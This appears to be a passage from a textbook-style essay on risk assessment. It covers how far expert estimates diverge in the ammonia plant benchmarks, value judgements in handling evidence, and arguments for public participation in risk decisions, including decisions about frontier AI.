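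The gap between the estimates hardly closed for the truck unloading arm. One team had split the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Published failure data covered only the first cause, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of the total. Lauridsen and colleagues call this estimate exceptionally pessimistic, and without it the ratio would be 40 instead of 14,000. The lower figures are not necessarily right, however, because an analyst who leaves out a cause for lack of data is in effect estimating its probability as zero.

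In Lauridsen and colleagues' figures, the teams' estimates still differed by a factor of 248 for the rupture of a ship's tank and 615 for the ship unloading arm, even with common inputs. For a truck's tank, the difference grew from a factor of about 150 to more than 3,000, because one team raised its estimate some 600-fold when it recalculated. Yet Lauridsen and colleagues describe the spread with common inputs as basically a factor of 10 to 100, except at the truck arm. Two teams also took a failure rate for the big refrigerated tank from the same source and chose figures 50 times apart.

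The teams also disagreed about how far the gas would spread. If a ship's tank ruptures over water, some of the ammonia dissolves and some evaporates. The physics was unsettled, so the teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8 to 60 per cent. For the refrigerated tank, they disagreed mainly because they interpreted "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some teams took it to mean that the whole contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank failed but the concrete wall around it held the liquid, and one team assumed that 40 per cent of the roof broke. For still weather, estimates of the distance at which the gas would kill about one person in a hundred ranged from 250 metres to nearly 5 kilometres.

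Planners use such estimates to decide where people may build houses. In the approach that Lauridsen and colleagues associate with France, planners consider how far the effects of a serious accident would reach. In the Dutch approach, planners consider the yearly chance of death for someone who stays in one place all the time.

| Edge of the zone | Smallest radius | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| A burst pressurised tank could kill (French approach) | 570 m | 3,800 m |
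| A burst pressurised tank could cause irreversible injury (French approach) | 1,510 m | 9,700 m |
| Yearly chance of death of 1 in 100,000 (Dutch limit for existing plants) | 125 m | 1,310 m |
| Yearly chance of death of 1 in a million (Dutch limit for new plants) | 820 m | 1,676 m |

Because area grows with the square of the radius, a 3,800-metre zone covers about 44 times as much land as a 570-metre one. The outer Dutch zone varied much less, but the choice of team could still matter to a homeowner. If the zones were perfect circles, three teams would put a house 1,000 metres from a new plant inside the zone and two would put it outside.

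On one test, all the teams that calculated probabilities found that the plant exceeded the Dutch limit for accidents that kill many people. Under that limit, an accident with a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 should kill no more than 10 people. The teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000 deaths. But the organisers had deliberately placed a crowded town near the plant, so the teams might not have agreed about a borderline case.

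The teams agreed much more closely on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. All six teams that used probabilities placed the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely, and five placed a break in one of the 4-inch pipes among the most likely. The seventh team counted how many independent failures would have to coincide, and it ranked the truck's tank among the most likely accidents because one or two failures would be enough. Lauridsen and colleagues point out that this method does not account for how strong each barrier is. The other six did not fully agree either, because the team that raised its estimate for the truck's tank ended up ranking that accident fourth out of 11.

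Still, a ranking of risks can be correct even when the estimates are too inaccurate to compare with a limit. If every frequency in an assessment is ten times too high, a plant manager can still use it to decide which pipe to reinforce first. But a regulator who compares the same figures with a limit of one in a million may close a plant that should have passed.

### Agreement is not accuracy

An obvious remedy is to make everyone use the same method. Ale, Golbach and colleagues (2002), in *Benchmark risk analysis models*, describe a Dutch exercise that came close to this. Participants applied five sets of tools to an imaginary plant and were told to follow the national guidelines, known as the coloured books. Their results lay largely within one order of magnitude, much closer agreement than in earlier exercises. But every participant departed from the guidelines in some way, because of their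 software, for convenience or on principle, and the results differed most where the methods were least established. Ale and colleagues did not expect regulators to notice such departures, and thought the spread would be hard to reduce further unless the law made the guidelines compulsory.

The plant and the tools differed from those in ASSURANCE, so the guidelines may not fully explain the result. But a common method at least makes it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient consultant.

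Whether the resulting estimate is correct is another matter. An estimate can be wrong because of an error that all the teams share, or because of one that a single team makes:

log(estimate) = log(true value) + shared error + individual error

Comparing teams' estimates reveals only the errors that the teams don't share. Suppose a valve fails once in 1,000 years, but the standard handbook lists once in 100,000 years. Five teams that rely on the handbook might report figures between once in 50,000 years and once in 200,000 years. Their figures would agree to within a factor of four, but all would be at least 50 times too low.

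Where measurements are possible, they can expose an error that many models share. ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III*, from a British committee on atmospheric dispersion, describes how 21 groups tested their models against field releases of ammonia from the 1980s and 1990s. Slides on the comparison from Britain's safety regulator, HSE (2022), show that some predictions matched the data well, but the overall spread was one to two orders of magnitude. In some tests, most models also predicted less gas far from the release than the instruments recorded. Requiring everyone to use a typical model would have preserved that error. There is no equivalent of a field trial for estimates of how often rare disasters happen. Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, call experimental validation of such estimates "virtually impossible".

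*Judgment in the Risk Decision Process*, a chapter of a 1996 report by the US National Research Council, describes a harmful assumption that British scientists shared after the Chernobyl accident. They assumed that radioactive caesium would soon become fixed in the soil, so that grass would not take it up and sheep would not eat it. Officials told farmers in Cumbria, in the north-west of England, that the problem would last a few weeks. The assumption was apparently based on the clay soils of southern England. Cumbria's acidic, peaty soils did not hold the caesium, and the sheep remained contaminated for much longer. A second team with the same assumption would have confirmed the wrong forecast.

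Analysts may underestimate how uncertain their estimates are. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an early exercise on the reliability of technical systems in which each team's margin of error was significantly narrower than the differences between the teams' estimates.

Analysts also have to use their judgement when the accident is specified in detail. In *Benchmark exercise on risk assessment methods*, Ham, Marangon and colleagues describe how nine organisations from seven countries assessed an imaginary hydrogen filling station. The first results varied so much that the organisers could hardly compare them, so they asked the participants to analyse four precisely specified leaks. One was an 8-millimetre leak inside the compressor building. The participants' estimates of how fast the gas would escape and how long it would stay flammable were mostly within a factor of two of each other. But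 their estimates of the explosion's pressure ranged from 0.2 to 12 bar, probably because some analysts assumed that the walls would give way early and others that they would hold.

### The choices before any number

The organisers of all these exercises told the teams what to study, but in a real dispute people often disagree about that first. The National Academies describe a case in Chester, Pennsylvania, a city of about 40,000 people, most of them African Americans on low incomes. It already had two oil refineries, a waste incinerator and several contaminated sites when someone proposed a plant for cleaning polluted soil. The state's environmental agency offered to estimate the health risk the new plant would add. This is a *marginal risk*, the risk a system adds to a stated baseline, which here was everything already in Chester.

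Community representatives objected that the city already had more than its share of pollution. If each plant is allowed to cause up to one extra cancer per 100,000 residents, ten plants that cause 0.8 each will all pass, but together they will cause eight. The regional office of the US Environmental Protection Agency agreed to study pollution in Chester as a whole. That study could cover what the state's estimate would have left out even if it were perfectly accurate, including how the pollutants interact, whether people in poor health would suffer more from a new source, and how Chester compared with richer towns nearby.

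The choice of problem can also determine which options people consider. In the early 1990s, California was spraying the insecticide malathion to protect its $2 billion fruit and vegetable industry from the Mediterranean fruit fly. Analysts studied how toxic the spray was and whether residents would obey warnings to stay indoors. Some residents could not understand the warnings because they did not speak English. The state assumed that the flies had just arrived on infested fruit and that spraying would therefore wipe them out.

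Critics replied that the flies were already breeding in California. If so, spraying could not eradicate them, and the state should have compared it with biological pest control, which would expose nobody to malathion. The critics added that the state stood to gain from assuming that the flies had not settled, because spraying was a cheap way to convince foreign buyers that the fruit was free of flies. Biologists can investigate whether the flies had settled, but the official risk analysis assumed they had not. More precise figures for malathion would not have corrected that assumption if it was wrong.

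Analysts must also choose which harms to count. In 1987, two men in Brazil broke open a capsule of radioactive caesium they had found while looking for scrap metal. Four people died and 50 needed treatment for contamination. Counting only these casualties would leave out the clean-up, which cost $20 million, and the fall by half in the wholesale value of the state's farm produce. Some objections are unrelated to the size of a harm. Opponents of fluoride in public water complain, among other things, that it takes away each person's choice, and estimates of the benefit to teeth do not address that complaint.

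Even when everyone agrees to count deaths, they have to decide what to divide them by. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in American coal mines fell sharply per million tons of coal but rose slightly per thousand miners. Both can happen because

deaths per ton = deaths per miner ÷ tons per miner

If each miner produces twice as much coal and the death rate per miner rises by 5 per cent, deaths per ton fall by almost half. A government that needs a certain amount of coal may reasonably prefer the figure per ton, while a union leader will want the figure per miner.

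Finally, analysts have to decide what to count as part of the system. The ASSURANCE teams did not analyse human and managerial factors in detail, although the system they studied included valves operated by people. An estimate of the danger from pesticides may assume that farm workers wear the protective clothing that official rules require. The National Academies report that many migrant workers in the United States did not, so this assumption led to serious underestimates.

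No assessment can include every option and every harm. The National Academies advise agencies to decide openly, before the analysis begins, which ones to include. They accept that agencies have limited money and that some people will oppose almost any decision.

### Estimates of AI risk

Because frontier AI has no long record of accidents, much of the published evidence on its gravest risks is expert opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Some respondents estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5 per cent. Others estimated the chance that humans would suffer such an outcome because they could not control advanced AI. Their median was 10 per cent, even though the first question covers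 this outcome and so its probability cannot be lower. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the wording may have affected the answers as much as beliefs about AI did.

Estimates also vary with expertise. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave a median of 3 per cent for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. Forecasters with strong records on other questions gave 0.38 per cent, about an eighth as much. Both studies are several years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. The respondents also had no equivalent of the ammonia plant's documents, so two people who gave different figures may have been imagining different systems, safeguards or uses.

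### How much evidence is enough?

Once people agree on the problem, the harms and the boundaries, they still have to judge the evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this judgment also depends on values. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of some ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

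A small calculation shows what is at stake. A company runs 300 independent trials of a system, with no failures, and a regulator requires a failure rate below 1 per cent. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the trials at 95 per cent confidence, the tester sets this chance equal to 5 per cent. For 99 per cent confidence, the tester sets it equal to 1 per cent:

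(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.99 per cent

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.01, so *p* ≈ 1.52 per cent

The system passes at 95 per cent confidence but fails at 99 per cent on the same data. The first standard requires 299 trials without a failure, and the second requires 459. Someone who mainly fears a faulty system will prefer the stricter standard, while someone who mainly fears delay may accept the other, and the trial results do not settle which of them is right.

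Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. Jeffrey thought they had little choice, because people may use one finding for many purposes that require different standards of proof. A vaccine might be pure enough for animals but not for children. In the example, the scientist could report a probability of about 95 per cent that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, assuming that every failure rate seemed equally likely before the trials. The regulator could then weigh the losses, as Anna and Ben did.

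Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that anyone who reports a probability of 95 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95 per cent, and so has judged the evidence for that hypothesis to be strong enough. Jeffrey's defenders could answer that a person can be fairly confident of something without accepting a further claim about their own confidence.

Heather Douglas made a more practical objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Scientists also make uncertain choices long before they have a probability to report. One of her cases was research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, in which experts who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed tumours. An expert who counts every doubtful slide as a tumour will raise more false alarms but miss fewer real dangers than one who counts none.

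The 300 trials could pose the same problem. Suppose the system did something odd in one of them, and the testers cannot agree whether it was a failure. If they count it as a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence rises from 0.99 to 1.57 per cent, and the probability that the rate is below 1 per cent falls from about 95 to about 80 per cent. A regulator who receives only one of these probabilities will not know that it depends on a judgement about a single trial.

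The scientist could report both, which is easy with one doubtful trial but much harder with a chemical plant. Lauridsen and colleagues urge analysts to state their assumptions clearly, but admit that a complete account is difficult. They also list the analyst's "conservatism", or degree of caution, among the causes of the differences they found. Small amounts of caution compound. An analyst who makes six choices in a row, each time picking a figure twice as high as a colleague would, ends up with an estimate 64 times higher.

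Jeffrey's division of labour therefore works well for the final decision but less well for the work leading up to it. This does not entitle analysts to report whatever result they like. Rudner's argument is about which mistake to risk when the evidence leaves room for doubt, so analysts have little choice when the evidence is overwhelming.

### Real hazards and assessed risks

Troxell and colleagues reject the conclusion that risk is only a matter of opinion, even though so much depends on the analyst. They regard a hazard as part of the world, able to cause harm whether or not anyone has noticed it. A brittle component can break before an inspector writes it down, and the ammonia in the tank was equally poisonous for all seven teams. An assessed risk, by contrast, exists only after someone has decided which consequences matter, who might suffer them and over what period. Those decisions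 are not arbitrary, because the hazard, the rules of probability and the evidence for the models limit what an analyst can reasonably claim.

Troxell and colleagues call such decisions political, meaning that they affect how people live together. This description fits Chester, where analysts had to choose whether to count the pollution that residents were already breathing. It fits the ammonia plant less well, because whether a pipe is 50 or 966 metres long is not a political question. Using common inputs for the 10-inch pipe reduced the disagreement between estimates from 20,000-fold to sixfold. It is therefore worth finding out why two estimates differ before treating the difference as a conflict of values.

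For the choices that do involve values, Troxell and colleagues propose that an assessment should cover four matters besides scenarios, probabilities and consequences:

- who bears the harm and who gets the benefit
- how the harm is spread over time, including slow and cumulative damage
- whether people consented to the risk and have any control over it
- how far analysts are unsure even what kinds of harm to expect

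They do not think every item on this list needs a number. They give the example of AI, whose most important harms may be too diffuse to list in advance, so demanding figures could hide what is at stake. Experts would keep their special role in technical questions. But the people exposed to a hazard may know of harms the analysts have missed, and Troxell and colleagues argue that it is too late to ask them once the assessment is finished.

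## Why should the people who bear a risk help decide whether it is acceptable?

An agency may consult the neighbours of a planned incinerator because they know things its engineers don't, because it owes them a say, or because it hopes to avoid a lawsuit. A person can accept any of these reasons and reject the others. A 1990 paper by Daniel Fiorino, a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), called them substantive, normative and instrumental respectively, and the National Academies take the distinction from that paper.

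### What the people at risk know

The migrant farm workers in the pesticide case knew they were not wearing protective clothing, although the analysts had assumed they were. People at risk can also tell analysts which distinctions matter. At Hanford, a nuclear weapons site in Washington State, a working group of interested parties asked for different analyses for land that people would later farm and land they would not. Someone who eats vegetables grown in contaminated soil may take in far more contamination than someone who walks across the soil.

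Participation can also lead to less caution. The US Food and Drug Administration had seen many promising drugs turn out to have unacceptable side effects, so it wanted extensive animal tests before it approved new trials in people. It resisted change at first, but after AIDS activists and doctors who ran trials became involved, it created faster procedures for some cases. In Anna and Ben's terms, the loss from withholding a good drug (*B*) is much larger for a patient with a fatal disease and no treatment than for one who can safely wait.

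This reason supports asking people questions, but not necessarily giving them a vote. An agency could send out a survey if that would produce the same information. A resident who knows nothing the engineers don't already know has no claim to take part on these grounds.

### What could justify imposing a risk

That resident may still object that other people are putting her in danger for their own benefit. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, first sorts the people concerned into those who face the risk, those who benefit and those who decide. One person can have more than one of these roles, and the next step is to look for ethically problematic combinations.

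| Activity | Who decides | Who benefits | Who faces the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | The skier | The skier | Mainly the skier |
| Leaving garden steps without a rail | The landlord | The landlord, who saves the cost | The tenant and visitors |
| Releasing a frontier AI model | The developer, within the law | The developer, its investors and its users | Users, and people who never use it |

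A comparison of total risks with total benefits ignores these roles. Suppose a chemical works earns its owners $10 million a year and raises the yearly chance of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of 1,000 neighbours. The expected loss is a tenth of a death a year, or $1 million if the analyst values a life at $10 million. The benefit is ten times the expected loss, so the works passes the test. But the owners receive all the benefit and the neighbours bear all the risk. The workers in the earlier wage example accepted the same extra risk for $1,000 a year each, whereas the neighbours get nothing and nobody asked them. Hansson objects that this weighing disregards persons, because it lets a gain to one person cancel a danger to another.

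A right not to be endangered would protect the neighbours, but without exceptions it would also forbid driving past a pedestrian. One solution is to apply the right only when the probability of harm exceeds some small limit. According to the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*, nobody has proposed a credible way to derive that limit, and it is implausible to set one without considering the benefits of the risky activity. Such a limit would also ignore how small risks add up, which is the problem that residents raised in Chester.

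Hansson's own proposal is that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, which is overridden only when the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Road traffic might qualify, since most people endangered by cars also travel by road or buy goods delivered by road. The chemical works would not qualify unless its neighbours gained something too. This is more a principle than a procedure, and Steigleder observes in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to say which risks are compatible with people's rights have not got beyond "philosophical sketches".

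One reason to ask the neighbours is that whether a bargain benefits someone depends partly on what that person wants. A payment of $1,000 may satisfy one neighbour and insult another. An official could in principle work out alone what the neighbours would have reason to accept, but another reason to ask them is that the owners would profit if the official overestimated it.

But requiring everyone's consent would block almost everything. If each of the 1,000 neighbours independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree would be only about 37 per cent (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The neighbours therefore need a way to decide together that gives no one a veto. The National Academies base the normative case on the principle that governments need the consent of the governed, which gives citizens a right to take part in public decisions and to know the grounds for them.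 Extending this right to a private company's decisions requires a further argument, such as that a company which endangers people without their consent exercises a similar kind of power over them.

### Trust and decisions that last

The instrumental argument is that people are more likely to trust and support a decision if they took part in it. In New Jersey, a task force wanted to test a rabies vaccine for raccoons by dropping baits from the air. People might come across the baits, and property owners had to agree to join the test area. The task force held meetings and ran a survey before the trial, and kept people informed during it. Afterwards, surveys found broad support for the experiment and for how the task force had handled public concerns. But the consultation may not have created this support, because the task force had already found widespread support before the trial.

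Good performance alone may earn trust only slowly. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001), a review of Paul Slovic's work on risk perception, describes a study of 45 imaginary news events about nuclear power. Many participants thought that an accident at a plant in another state would strongly affect their trust, but that a year without safety problems would have little effect. Slovic concludes that officials should share power with the public because attempts to reassure people are likely to fail.

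Participation may also protect a decision from later challenges, because those who helped to make it have less reason to sue. In the early 1990s the EPA had to propose limits on the by-products of disinfectants in drinking water, but it lacked data and so expected opponents to challenge any rule in court. It invited the interested parties to negotiate. They agreed on provisional limits, a second rule requiring large water suppliers to collect the missing data, and a plan to reconsider the limits in a few years.

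A company can win people's trust for a dangerous product, so trust is not evidence of safety. People can also trust a decision without taking part in it. The National Academies note that the public has long relied on the institutions that oversee airline safety, although few passengers understand the technology.

### AI and the meaning of "safe"

In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) make a further argument for participation, based on the vagueness of the word "safe". They compare it with an ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. If someone removes one grain at a time, when does it stop being a heap? They find three kinds of response in philosophy, each with a counterpart in work on AI.

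Some philosophers hold that an exact boundary exists and that people just don't know where it is. The corresponding approach in AI is to infer what people want from their behaviour and build a system that provides it. This resembles Starr's method and has the same weakness as a guide to what people value. Dobbe and colleagues add that observing enough behaviour may require surveillance.

Others think nothing in the world favours one boundary over another. In AI, people with a similar view hold that human values are too varied for any single scheme, and that people must be able to refuse a system. Dobbe and colleagues doubt that refusal alone can show what to build instead. Still others think a word means whatever a community agrees it means. AI researchers who take this approach write formal definitions, for example of fairness between groups. But communities use the same word differently,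 and a definition that suits programmers may leave out what matters to everyone else.

An example shows why more mathematics may not help. Imagine an AI system that advises callers whether to go to hospital. Its designers could try to minimise

Loss = *a* × missed emergencies + *b* × needless visits + *c* × breaches of privacy

A computer can search for the design with the smallest loss, but only after someone has chosen *a*, *b* and *c*. Suppose one design catches more emergencies but stores every caller's medical history, while another keeps no records. A committee may conclude that neither is better. If the two were equal, a trivial improvement to one, such as a slightly faster answer, would settle the choice. If the improvement doesn't settle it, the options are what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls "on a par", which means they are comparable in importance, but neither is better and they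 are not equal. Chang calls decisions between such options hard choices. She had a single chooser in mind, and Dobbe and colleagues extend the idea to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power.

They find hard choices throughout development, in deciding what a system is for, what information it uses, how to test it, and how people can challenge it once it is in use. They want developers to give those affected ways to object at each stage, and to keep open the option of not building the system.

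An authority can remove the vagueness by decree, as the English housing rules did by setting the threshold at 1,000 points. Someone who favours calculation could cite this in reply to Dobbe and colleagues, but the formula did not determine where the threshold should go, so that part of their argument still holds. Their argument does not establish who should set the threshold. A parliament could do it, so the claim that affected people should take part depends on the earlier arguments about knowledge, justification and trust.

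In *AI's Risky Business*, Budish (2021) also prefers dialogue among stakeholders to a purely numerical approach, and warns that programmers' need for unambiguous instructions pushes policymakers towards rules that a computer can follow. Budish accepts that dialogue is less predictable, which is a drawback for a company that wants to know in advance whether it may release a product.

The argument about justification is especially strong for AI developers, because a developer that decides whether a model is safe enough also earns money from releasing it. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudster with a cloned voice may never have used the product that cloned it. Developers bear some of the harm through lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and many of the people at risk also benefit from AI. But the two groups' interests can still differ, as they did in the case of the company that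 paid for only one-eleventh of the damage from an accident.

Strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was not careless, could bring those interests closer together without public participation. It works best for harms that victims can trace to the company and that money can repair. A company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets and insurance, and no payment can compensate a person who has died.

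### Do people judge risks too badly?

In the late 1980s the EPA compared its experts' views on risk with the public's. As Sunstein recounts, the public's five greatest health concerns included radioactive waste, radiation from nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites. The experts ranked none of these as high risks. The public put indoor air pollution and radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses, at the bottom, but the experts ranked both as high. The agency noted with concern that its policies and budget seemed to follow the public's ranking.

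In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, who later became a Supreme Court justice, blamed inconsistent regulation on a cycle of public fear, reactions in Congress and technical uncertainty. One of his examples is a set of sewage rules that would save one life every five years but cause ten additional cancer deaths in the same period, because they would encourage operators to burn the waste. Breyer proposed an independent agency with enough prestige and authority to make regulation consistent. According to Sunstein, its specialists would move resources from small risks to large ones, and elected politicians could overrule them.

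Sunstein supports this proposal with evidence from psychology. People judge how common a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example. In Slovic's studies, they overestimated deaths from tornadoes, botulism and murder, and underestimated deaths from strokes, asthma and diabetes. Sunstein argues that better priorities could prevent tens of thousands of deaths, cut costs by tens of billions of dollars, or do some of both, and he worries that broad participation in highly technical matters would simply increase public fear. He still wants experts to listen to the public, since some deaths are particularly bad and regulation needs public support to work, but he wants governments to respond to people's values and not to their errors.

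It is hard to tell whether someone's objection to a risk comes from a factual error or from a value. At Breyer's confirmation hearing in 1994, Senator Joseph Biden said Americans already knew that coal dust killed more people than nuclear power did, but feared reactors more. He called it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to suppose that a cost-benefit analysis would change their values. One test is to ask people whether they would still object to a reactor if they accepted the experts' estimate of the risk. Those who would drop their objection may be making a factual error, while those who would keep it, perhaps because future generations will have to guard the waste, are expressing a value.

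Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argue in *Fear of Democracy* (2005) that facts and values are harder to separate than this test suggests. They say that people form beliefs about risks that fit their view of a good society, and they call this tendency cultural cognition. On this view, fears that Sunstein considers irrational express cultural values, so experts who set those fears aside also set aside many people's ideas about how to live. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006), a reply to Sunstein, Kahan and Slovic add that cultural outlooks influence experts too.

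The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) describes supporting evidence from several studies that people who scored highest on measures of careful, effortful thinking were the most divided about climate change, fracking and concealed handguns. This counts against the idea that poor reasoning causes these disputes, because careful thinkers should then agree more. It also creates a problem for supporters of participation, since people who use their intelligence to defend their group's beliefs may do the same in a public meeting. Expressing a value also doesn't make a belief about a probability true. Kahan and colleagues accept that regulation should be rational as well as respectful of different outlooks, and say that devising procedures for this is difficult.

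A person may also have good reason to fear a risk more than the experts do. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that experts have made mistakes before, and that the chance of another mistake may be the largest part of the risk for everyone else. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of a fatal accident at one in a million, but a resident thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that they are badly wrong and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. Her own estimate is then

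0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 11/1,000,000

This is 11 times the official figure, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility of expert error. Given that some estimates in the ammonia exercises differed by factors of thousands, a 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake seems modest. In *Regulating Risks*, a review of Breyer's book, Pollak (1995) also questioned quantitative risk assessment, the supposedly scientific part of the process.

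### Extremes, delay and capture

Even people who judge risks sensibly on their own may do worse together. Kuran and Sunstein, in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), describe how a belief can spread through a community with little evidence behind it. One resident says the well is poisoned. A second takes this as evidence and repeats it, and a third hears it from both. A fourth has doubts but keeps quiet to avoid offending the neighbours. Soon the whole street seems to agree, although only the first resident had any evidence.

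Supporters of participation can reply that officials are also vulnerable to such pressures, and Sunstein accepts that they are as prone as anyone to judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. Supporters can also choose participants who disagree with one another, so that no belief spreads unopposed. In *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989), Fiorino discusses a proposal by Harvey Brooks for lay juries or citizens' commissions whose members would study an issue closely, question experts, and be protected from lobbyists and the media. Whether such groups avoid extremes in practice is an empirical question.

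Participation also takes time. The National Academies recommend it but admit that it can cost more and can help people who benefit from delay, since they can keep demanding more discussion. Organised interests also have a stronger incentive to take part. Suppose a rule would cost one company $10 million and bring a million people $20 each. The total benefit is twice the cost, but the company could reasonably spend $1 million fighting the rule, while few people would give up an afternoon for $20. Fiorino, who favours participation, found that at the national level in the United States it took place mostly through interest groups and professionals, and that the participation movement of the 1960s and 1970s had encouraged litigation instead of discussion.

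Leaving decisions to regulators would not remove this imbalance, because companies lobby regulators too. Agencies can reduce it by paying for participants' travel and giving them access to independent experts, as the National Academies suggest. To limit delay, the Academies recommend standard procedures for routine decisions, such as renewing a permit, and broader deliberation for decisions that are new, complex or highly controversial.

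### Secrets and decisions already made

A developer that discovers how its model could help someone make a biological weapon cannot safely describe the method at a public meeting, and it may also have trade secrets to protect. But people don't need to know how the weapon works to say how large a chance of 1,000 deaths they would accept. Secrecy therefore limits their role in the analysis more than their role in choosing an acceptance criterion. They would still need someone they trust, such as an independent inspector with access to the secrets, to check whether the model meets the criterion.

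Some people who want more participation raise a different objection. They fear that consultation will make a decision the authorities have already made look legitimate. Rowe and Frewer's *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* distinguishes communication, consultation and participation by the flow of information. In communication the organisers inform the public, in consultation the public informs the organisers, and in participation information flows both ways. A company that publishes a safety report and invites comments has communicated and consulted, but it has not necessarily discussed the report with the public.

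The National Academies call the worst form of late consultation "decide, announce, defend". In East Liverpool, Ohio, the authorities put off the definitive risk analysis of a hazardous waste incinerator until test burns could take place. Some neighbours feared that by then the owners would have invested so much that the government could not refuse permission, whatever the analysis found. They therefore distrusted the whole process, and the test burns increased the controversy. The remedy is to consult people earlier, while refusal is still possible. Before taking part, people can ask the organisers which options remain open and what sort of response from the public would change the plan.

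### Who should decide?

There are several arrangements between leaving everything to experts and putting every risk to a public vote.

| Arrangement | Who estimates the risk | Who sets the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on the public's behalf | Experts | Elected politicians, or regulators who answer to them |
| Division of labour | Experts | Citizens |
| Participation throughout | Experts, with stakeholders helping to choose the questions and assumptions | Stakeholders and officials discuss it together |

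Worries about errors, delay and secrecy favour letting officials decide on the public's behalf. The instrumental argument may favour this too where people already trust the regulator, as in aviation. Whether people at risk get a justification they could accept depends on how well politicians and regulators represent them. A Brookings paper on risk regulation describes the central problem as citizens' difficulty in knowing whether regulators are acting in their interest. Regulators also make value judgements. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, notes that they must define who or what is at risk and how much risk is tolerable, and argues that these definitions can exclude marginalised groups. AI creates another gap in representation, because a model can harm people abroad who have no vote in the country where its developer is based.

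The division of labour fits Sunstein's advice to respond to the public's values but not to its errors. It also gives people at risk a say in what others may do to them, and it can work when the technical details are secret. The EPA adopted a version of it in the 1980s. It kept scientific assessment separate from the policy decision but opened the assumptions behind the assessment to public scrutiny. The weakness of dividing the work this way is that estimates already contain choices about what to count, as the Chester case showed. Citizens who see only the finished estimate cannot point out a hazard the analysts missed.

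The argument about what people know therefore most strongly supports involving them throughout the process, as both the National Academies and Dobbe and colleagues recommend. The distrust in East Liverpool also supports this, because the neighbours there objected to the order of the steps as well as to the incinerator. Participation throughout takes more time and gives organised interests more opportunities to influence the decision, so the case for it is strongest for new and disputed technologies, such as frontier AI, and weakest for routine decisions.

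In the process that the National Academies recommend, the people who bear a risk take part throughout and inform the decision, but public officials may still make it. A frontier AI developer that adopted this process voluntarily would learn more about the risks and might earn more trust. But unless a law gave the final decision to someone else, the developer would still make it while profiting from release.

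## How do groups deliberate about risk, and does it work?

The National Academies recommend a process they call "analytic-deliberative". Analysts measure, model and calculate, while experts, officials and the people affected discuss what to calculate and what the results mean. *Principles for Risk Characterization*, a chapter of the Academies' 1996 report, recommends alternating these two activities from the start, so that discussion shapes the analysis and the analysis informs the next discussion. The discussion begins before there is a proposal, and experts take part alongside everyone else. By contrast, at an ordinary public hearing, an agency has already made a proposal, and citizens speak while officials listen.

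### A negotiation about drinking water

The National Academies' *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation* divides the work into steps: framing the problem, deciding who takes part, choosing which options and harms to study, gathering and interpreting information, and summarizing it. Participants can return to an earlier step at any time. The EPA's negotiation over disinfectants in drinking water, which began in 1992, went through all these steps. Chlorine kills microbes, but it also reacts with organic matter in the water to form by-products, some of which cause cancer.

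An outside firm first did more than 40 interviews with water suppliers, environmentalists, consumer groups and others. The EPA then proposed a 17-member committee and added one member after public comment. Makers of chlorine and treatment equipment also wanted a seat. They knew the technology well but had a strong interest in keeping chlorine in use, so as a compromise they joined a technical working group that advised the committee.

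The EPA saw the problem as a trade-off, in which fewer by-products might mean more microbes, and it expected to set maximum levels for the by-products. Some members disagreed, arguing that if suppliers protected rivers and reservoirs, or filtered the water first, chlorine would have less organic matter to react with and the trade-off might disappear. The committee never agreed on a single definition of the problem. Instead, members listed the qualities of a good rule, such as protecting health, treating communities fairly and being affordable, and later judged the proposals against this list.

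They then sent questions to the working group. Three weeks after the first session, it presented 31 possible ways of treating water, ten of which it had already evaluated. The answers often raised new questions. Once members knew what each treatment would cost a household, they asked for the national cost, and the working group replied that nobody could calculate it without better data on untreated water across the country.

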